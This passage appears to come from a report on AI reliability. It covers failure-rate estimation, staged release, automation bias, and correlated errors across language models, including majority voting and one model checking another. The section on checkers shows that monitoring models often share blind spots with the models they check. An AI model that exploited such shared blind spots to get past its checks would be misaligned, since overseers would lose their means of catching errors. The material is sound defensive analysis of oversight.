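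A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that close is far more informative than 900 test queries without a failure would be alone. The experiments used Claude models from 2024 and extended at most a thousandfold beyond the test, whereas widely used models answer billions of queries a day. They also tested harmful behaviour, and ordinary mistakes may not follow the same trend.

The researchers did not study distribution shift, which is the more serious gap for accidents. Their method works when the worst cases in use are more extreme versions of bad cases already in the test. Bhatia's puzzle model failed on easy boards, and testing it on the hardest of the random boards would not have revealed this.

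### Proving limited properties

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones no tester would think of. In the imaginary water utilities, engineers could put a small program between the AI model and the pumps and prove that this program never passes on a dose below a fixed minimum, whatever the model recommends.

Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description it uses may not match the real system and its surroundings. Computers have greatly reduced the first problem since 1993, because they can now check every step of very long proofs. The second problem remains, since the proof about the pumps would hold even if ash in the reservoir made the fixed minimum too low to disinfect the water. To prove that the model always picks a safe dose, engineers would first need to formally define a safe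 dose for every condition the reservoir could be in.

### Staged release as a test

A developer can also release a system to a small share of users and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This tests it on real inputs, which removes much of the mismatch between test and use. If the system will make a million decisions a day at full release, a trial with 1% of users would take 300 days to reach 3 million decisions, and a trial with 10% would take 30 days. A 30-day deadline for adopting new models, such as the Pentagon's, would therefore leave little time for a smaller trial.

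Each stage of a gradual release supports only a modest expansion. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone with no other evidence, a run of length t₀ without failure gives a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that the next stretch of length t will also be free of failures. The chance of getting through the same amount of use again without failure is therefore 50%, and the chance of getting through nine times as much is 10%. Evidence from earlier tests can improve these odds, but only if it is strong.

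Any failure during the trial harms real users, and detecting it depends on monitoring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live use to estimate how much longer a release can continue at low risk. Even a perfectly monitored trial covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. If the grid operator in a cold northern region tried its new model from May to September, the model could make millions of correct decisions without encountering a single ice storm.

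## How people come to trust a system beyond what it can do

A deployed system's failure rate depends partly on what people ask it to do. Someone who tries an AI model on a few tasks has to guess where else it will work. Such guesses are usually sound for human colleagues, whose skills tend to go together, but when an AI's competence is uneven, they can lead people to rely on it for tasks where it fails.

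### Inferring competence from a few answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of guess the human generalization function. Its input is a question and the model's answer, and its output is a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

These beliefs influence which questions people give the model. A benchmark scores every model on the same mix of questions, but a model's score in use is

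Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)).

Here f is the model, x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer. t(x, f(x)) is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. h(x|f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. The vertical bar means "given", and h depends on f because users choose questions based on what they believe about this particular model. Multiplying h by t and adding up over all questions gives the fraction of its work that the model gets right.

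A better model can therefore do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do all three. If the user gives the first model only arithmetic and divides the second model's questions equally among the three topics, the scores are:

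- First model: 1 × 1 = 100%
- Second model: (⅓ × 1) + (⅓ × 0) + (⅓ × 1) = 67%

An exam covering the three topics equally would have reversed the models' ranking, with scores of 33% and 67%. The second model also does useful calculus that the first can't, so it may still be the better choice if wrong answers do little harm, but it is probably the worse choice if a wrong answer can collapse a bridge.

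To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. They used the results to train a program that predicts people's beliefs, then compared its predictions with the performance of eight language models.

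When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a cautious user who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, though only slightly behind the much weaker Alpaca, which came first with 0.392. At this setting the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the results imply that people gave every model a roughly 60% chance of getting those right. People overestimated all eight models on these questions by much more than the models' scores differed.

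### Judging AI by what people find hard

Those models are now several generations old, but people may misjudge newer ones because of the same mistaken assumption. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to do better on problems that people find easy. They also raised their estimates of its ability more after it solved a hard problem than after an easy one.

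This way of thinking makes it hard to divide work sensibly between humans and AI. When an AI beats people at one task, observers infer that it is more capable and expect it to beat them at the next task too. In another experiment, participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times and saw the result after each choice. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best strategy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, for an average of 72%.

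After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants still gave everything to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". The share choosing the best plan was 55% with the chatbot version and 73% with the black box. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

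Human judgments of difficulty can sometimes help predict where a model will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well newer models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on the predictions that human experts had rated as easier, but the models' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Experts may therefore be able to anticipate some failures in their own field, even if ordinary users often can't.

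People's reactions to strange failures also vary. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts contained errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the tool had failed on easy diagrams and 25 cents when it had failed on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

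Bids were only 6 cents lower after five errors in ten than after one. A participant who expected the same success rate to continue, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have kept bids low even after a good record.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if the pattern is clear. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. The pattern in their experiment was unusually clear because all the errors fell at one end of the range of difficulty. Users would have no such pattern to learn from before ash fell into a reservoir or an ice storm hit a power grid.

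### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" and measured how misplaced trust affects skilled work. In a 2023 experiment, 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus training materials on how to use it well.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Those who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and received quality ratings that were more than 30% higher.

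The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human guidance. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary.

| Group | Correct advice | Average time | Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 |
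|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training materials | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Most of the consultants who worked without AI got this task right, so it was within their ability. Those who used GPT-4 finished sooner but were wrong more often. Consultants who received training as well as GPT-4 did no better than those given GPT-4 alone and may have done worse, although that difference could be due to chance. The graders, who did not know the correct answer, found the AI-assisted advice more persuasive even when it was wrong. A manager who judged the advice by the quality of its writing would therefore have been more likely to approve a bad recommendation.

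The experiment included only one task of this kind, so it can't show how often consultants encounter such tasks in ordinary work. Current models might also solve it easily. The experiment still shows that experienced professionals can reach the wrong conclusion by following an AI system, even when they have all the evidence they need.

### How well people catch errors

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to question it, when other evidence should prompt a check. It matters most in organisations that count on human reviewers to catch an AI system's mistakes.

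In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers said the figures came from an AI, but had prepared them by hand to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table. They did worst on errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for which emissions counted, catching just 31%.

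People who had expressed more doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for the best reviewers made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, though participants received no feedback on them.

Participants who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than the others did. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. For a hospital or power company, a missed error may be far worse than a false alarm, so reviewers there should be able to reject an output without extra work.

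Experts can also be misled by wrong AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

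*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In its trial, pathologists became less accurate with AI in 0.6% of assessments and improved more often than they got worse.

How often bad advice gets through depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how readily people follow it. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of the wrong advice they receive. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, bad advice gets through in 0.6% of cases. If a distribution shift makes the AI wrong in half of cases, bad advice gets through in 15%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. A reassuring trial on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of how much protection reviewers would provide in an emergency.

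### Why long reliable service weakens checking

A good record gives people a reason to check less. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, L is the loss from missing the error and c is the cost of a check, then a check that always finds the error is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

A chemist at the imaginary water utility could estimate p, the chance that the model fails on a given night, from experience. After n good nights in a row, the chance of another is estimated as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so p is about 8% after ten good nights and 0.14% after two good years. The same check then seems about sixty times less valuable. This reasoning is sound if the coming nights resemble the past ones, but two years without wildfire ash provide no evidence about how the model handles ash.

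Limited attention adds to the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The review covered aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day from a system that errs once in 10,000 will meet an error about once in 100 working days. The reviewer's other duties present problems every day, so the reviewer's attention shifts to them.

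Reduced checking can also hide errors, which makes the system look more reliable and seems to justify even fewer checks. Over time, staff may lose the skill to check at all.

People sometimes use AI even when it brings no benefit. In experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody expected to use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and none on easy ones. These short experiments can't show how habits change over years of use, but they suggest that people's reliance on AI doesn't closely follow its usefulness.

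### The cost of trusting too little

Rejecting good advice can also be fatal, for example when a doctor dismisses a correct AI diagnosis and the patient goes untreated. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The title of another study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), indicates that both kinds of mistake can occur in the same group.

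Strange errors can drive people away from a system that is usually right. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. All the mistakes were equally unhelpful, but some were easier to understand. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is baffling. Given a choice between links to the chatbot and to parenting articles, 49% of participants who had seen understandable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen baffling ones.

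An imaginary hospital network with 1,000 cases a day illustrates the effects of trusting an AI too much or too little. Doctors working alone are right 85% of the time. The AI is right 95% of the time on ordinary days but only 40% on rare bad days, such as during an outbreak of a new disease. Always following the AI produces 100 more correct diagnoses than ignoring it on an ordinary day, and 450 fewer on a bad day. If every mistake does the same harm, always following the AI is better than always ignoring it as long as fewer than about 18% of days are bad.

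If a system rarely meets bad conditions, trusting it too little can do more total harm than trusting it too much. But the harm from too much trust comes all at once. A network might be able to correct 100 scattered errors a day but not 450 extra errors in one day, especially if every neighbouring network uses the same AI. Doctors would do best to follow the AI on ordinary days and stop on bad ones, but they can do this only if they can tell the difference in time.

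### What reduces misplaced trust

One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call measures like this, which interrupt automatic acceptance, "cognitive forcing". *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

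*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations of an AI system's answers reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A reader can quickly compare a quotation with its source, but checking a treatment plan may take as long as writing one.

Showing people a model's written reasoning doesn't solve this. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify which parts of a model's reasoning its later steps depended on, and none was right more than half the time. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such text can also lead people to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task, but does not test this experimentally.

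Listing sources may help more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. But in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the number of citations swayed evaluators, as did length and formality, so a list of sources can also create unwarranted trust.

Another option is to display how confident the AI is, but this helps people spot a bad answer only if the confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. *SciPredict* found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and Bhatia's puzzle model was highly confident in its first wrong moves. In an experiment with 300 people, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that seeing an overly cautious AI's probabilities made people's own confidence match their accuracy better. That is useful, but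 it doesn't warn people when a particular answer is wrong.

People could also practise on known failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) explores how to turn a model's past mistakes into simple rules, such as watching for questions that contain negations. Related experiments have had mixed results. Seeing errors lowered people's bids in the study by Anthis and colleagues, but lower bids reflect less trust overall, not knowledge of where the tool fails. Many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still divided work poorly after 60 rounds of feedback. Retraining a model can also make rules about its mistakes outdated, and people can practise only on failures that have already been found.

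A simpler approach is to base the amount of checking on how much harm an error could do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who tried an AI agent were happy to let it handle advice and low-stakes tasks alone, but wanted to approve actions they could not undo. The study is small and measured preferences, not accidents. Still, this rule works even if nobody knows where the system's gaps are. A water utility could keep its nightly check no matter how good the model's record is, because one wrong dose could harm a whole city.

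## Why separate deployments fail together, and how far mixing models helps

The danger from AI systems depends on how often they fail together as well as on how often each one fails. For example, if one water utility gets its disinfectant dose wrong, its neighbours can send tankers of clean water, but if a hundred utilities get it wrong on the same night, nobody nearby can help.

Suppose each utility's system fails in 1% of fire seasons. Among a hundred utilities, an average of one fails each season, whichever systems they use. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same season is less than one in ten million. If all hundred utilities run the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the chance of a hundred failures in a season is 1%.

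Researchers call this a monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea for algorithms in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each organisation yet leave them all worse off, because their errors coincide. Their definition covered organisations that use exactly the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to similarly built systems.

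If the hundred utilities were split evenly between two models that fail independently, fifty would fail in about 2% of seasons and all hundred in one season in 10,000. The average would still be one failure a season. The split helps if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does when the working utilities can supply the others. It can increase the harm if the second model is much worse than the first.

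### What deployments can share

| What they share | How it makes failures coincide |
|---|---|
| The same model | Every copy has the same gaps |
| A common update | One faulty release reaches every user at about the same time |
| Training data | Models from different companies learn the same misleading cues and lack the same rare cases |
| Methods | Similar designs and rewards produce similar habits |
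| Tools | A fault in a shared search service or software library affects every model that relies on it |
| Information at the moment of decision | Different models receive the same false reading and respond to it in the same way |

A shared update can stop systems that were working well, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did to Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Shared information can also mislead systems that have nothing else in common, for example when AI traders react to the same false news report.

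Switching to another vendor removes only some of these links. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two vendors may train their models differently but on much the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs that nine leading models wrote in C. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

### How many independent systems a group is worth

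Suppose N systems each estimate the same quantity. Each system's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely its errors scatter, and any two systems' errors have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average error comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N²:

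Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding systems shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but doesn't change ρσ². With 100 systems and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.01 if ρ is 0 and 0.307 if ρ is 0.3. At ρ = 0.3, no number of systems can bring it below 0.3. Since 1/0.307 is about 3.3, the hundred correlated systems reduce the variance about as much as three independent ones would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same arithmetic on nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the number of independent votes was

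9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli had deliberately included many items that divided people, which raises the error rates, but two other datasets of this kind also gave between 2 and 2.5 effective votes.

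### Backups with a common cause

An average is useful for forecasting, but someone who installs backups wants to know how often they will all fail together. If three backups each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three will fail together one time in a million (0.01³).

Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from a common cause, such as a bad update that stops all three. The chance of losing all three is then about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than before, even though each backup is as reliable as it was. Adding a fourth backup with the same weakness would barely reduce this risk, but halving the share of failures with a common cause would halve it.

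The correlation between any two of these backups is only about 0.1, but correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of day, and three backups called A, B and C.

| Kind of day | Installation X | Installation Y |
|---|---|---|
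| Dry | A and B fail | A fails |
| Wet | A and C fail | B fails |
| Windy | B and C fail | C fails |
| Icy | None fails | All three fail |

In both installations, each backup fails on half of all days and each pair fails together on a quarter of all days, so the failures of any two backups are uncorrelated. Yet all three backups fail together on every icy day in Y and never in X.

Chen measured the same kind of gap in real models. On 330 mathematics questions, 67 models from 21 developers, including the leading models of mid-2026, were all wrong on 5.2%. Calculations from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a smaller test on programming problems also found more shared failures than predicted.

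### How similar the errors of AI models are

The early evidence on shared components was mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained small models for several prediction tasks on German credit records and US census data. They divided the share of people whom every model got wrong by the share expected if the models failed independently, so a ratio above 1 meant the models tended to fail the same people. Models trained on the same records usually shared more failures than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had almost identical average error rates, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

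Bommasani and colleagues then tested foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs. Image classifiers built on the same foundation model failed on the same celebrity photographs less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what they had expected. They suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch, whose only training data was celebrity photographs, had all learned the quirks of that collection. The foundation model had been trained on a much larger and more varied collection.

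Classifiers also shared more failures when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained the whole network. A shared foundation model can therefore increase or reduce the failures that systems have in common, depending on how developers adapt it and what they would have used instead.

A later study of more than 350 finished language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

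Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even across companies and designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying both would have given a customer almost no variety.

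The researchers also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The gap shows how little applying to another firm would have helped these people, though it doesn't measure unfair rejections, because some of them may have been poor candidates for the job.

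Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tackled a problem with simple comparisons, which is that two accurate models agree often just because both are right. Their measure compares the observed agreement c with the agreement e that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 0 means that models agree no more than they would if they were independent, and 1 means complete agreement. Among 130 models, κ rose with capability, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain the trend.

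Both studies used models that are now old, but the correlation between errors persists in Chen's 2026 data. Adding a second developer's model reduced it only slightly. Among 15 models on a mix of standard tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Yang and Wang (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Benchmark Illusion*. Using model answers mostly from 2024, they found that top models disagreed on 16% to 38% of questions in two demanding tests. In a literacy trial, the estimated benefit of the teaching programme also ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on which of eight models graded the pupils' essays.

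The two findings are compatible. Suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% and they would choose the same wrong answer on another 1%, so they would disagree on 50%. Disagreement of 16% to 38% is well below that. If two such models disagree on 27% of questions, and pick the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, then both must be wrong on about 21% of questions, compared with 9% if they were independent. Comparing their answers would expose many mistakes but still miss many others.

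### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Software engineers have faced this problem since at least the late 1970s, when they began to propose N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the majority output wins. This would greatly improve reliability if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they probably wouldn't, even if the teams had no contact.

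Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A program chosen at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that arrive in use. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability (E[θ])², where θ is the share of programs that fail on a given input. The actual probability is higher by Var(θ), the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. For example, if each input in a certain 1% causes half of all programs to fail, and no program fails on the rest, a program fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times the 0.0025% expected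 if their failures were independent.

In the same model, majority voting lowers the failure rate on an input if fewer than half of programs fail on it, and raises the rate if more than half do. If θ is the fraction of programs that fail on the input, a majority of three programs fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. Voting among three programs therefore cuts a 10% failure rate to 2.8% but raises a 60% rate to 65%. With nine programs, the 60% rate would rise to 73%.

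Some questions are harder than others for language models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a test of about 12,000. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect no such questions, even if each model were wrong 70% of the time. The answer key may be wrong for a few of the 160, in which case correct answers would have been marked as errors.

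Items can be hard for the models even when people agree about them. In Kohli's main experiment, how much people disagreed about each item explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. A utility's engineers might therefore consider an input routine even though most models fail on it.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repetition

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After passing 200 random tests, every program ran on the same million inputs.

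Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some inputs caused eight programs to fail. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, they gave very similar answers.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the shared failures to particular faults and concluded that small differences in how teams work would do little to prevent such failures.

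For decades, cost limited further trials, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus took advantage of this to repeat the experiment with AI programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entrance test and were then run on a million random inputs.

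At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from a single mistake in geometry. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would cover them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

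Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes.

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the average by two-thirds even though the failures were not independent. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures each. The 95th percentile hardly changed, because voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

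The results fit Eckhardt and Lee's model closely. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on a few hundred inputs each, largely the same 419. That makes θ about 0.375 on those inputs, and the formula for a majority of three gives a failure rate of about 32%. In the experiment, just under 32% of the groups had any failures. If 30 of the 48 programs had made the circle mistake, voting would have made these failures more common.

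### Voting among different models

A vote among models can only choose an answer that at least one of them gives. If the models are all wrong together on a fraction β of questions, a vote can be right at most 1 − β of the time. The same limit applies to a router, a program that decides which model handles each question. On Chen's mathematics test, β was 5.2%, so the limit was 94.8%.

In practice, combinations of models usually fall short of the ceiling. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models, and the best achieved only 9% of the possible improvement over the strongest single model, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. One router was itself a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, and it sent every question to the same model. The wording of a question apparently gave little sign of which model would get it right.

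*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a professional field. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* notes that a shared failure can look like successful corroboration, and here someone who saw most of the models agree would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

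Chen still found that, among models of similar quality, a mixed group did better than a group with highly correlated errors. Voting helps most when the members are about equally good and only a minority makes any given mistake, as with the coding agents. Adding weaker models that share the majority's mistakes can make the result worse than the best model alone.

An organisation can also use a second system to raise an alarm instead of casting a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This method works without identifying which program is right, but it misses every case in which both make the same mistake.

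### When a second check adds real independence

The danger in using one model to check another is that both may accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate this risk into two parts. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

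If the two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker with a 15% error rate lowers it to 8.1%, so a modest gain in accuracy can help as much as a substantial gain in variety.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of 15 models, using small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared acceptance in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring it for a particular pair is much more informative than checking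 whether the models come from different developers.

Models used as judges may also favour models that resemble them. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a larger Meta model's. Meta's model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

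Changing the method can help more than changing the model. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's argument and shows that using different development methods reduces the chance of simultaneous failure. If different inputs are difficult for different methods, the extra term becomes a covariance that can be close to zero or even negative. For example, a dosing model might fail only when ash is in the reservoir, and a chlorine meter only in hard frost. If ash and frost never coincide, the two never fail together, whereas independent failures would sometimes coincide.

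Ghanem applies this reasoning to AI systems that check one another. A rule-based check, such as the water utilities' fixed minimum dose, doesn't inherit gaps from training data, so it can add real independence for the faults it covers. A formal proof can do the same, but neither catches an error in the specification, such as a minimum dose that is too low for ash-laden water.

Catching that error takes a different source of information, such as a meter that measures the chlorine left in the treated water. The meter has to work separately from the sensors that feed the model, or one false reading could affect both. A chemist can also check the model's recommendation, but the check is less independent if the chemist sees the recommendation first. If engineers ask the same AI model to write the safety rule, the rule may have the same blind spot.

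Ghanem proposes a test of whether a check is independent. Engineers measure how often the checker misses the model's own mistakes, then divide that rate by how often it misses mistakes that someone planted without the model's help. A ratio near 1 suggests independence, and a higher ratio means the checker and the model share blind spots. If a checker misses 5% of planted wrong doses but 20% of the model's own, the ratio is 4.

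Such a test needs enough real mistakes, so it works best for fairly common faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. If the dosing model and the meter each fail on one day in a thousand, independence predicts a joint failure on one day in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that figure would take about 3 million days without a joint failure. A hundred utilities pooling their records would need 82 years, assuming that failures at different utilities don't coincide.

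## Finance: shared errors in markets and banks

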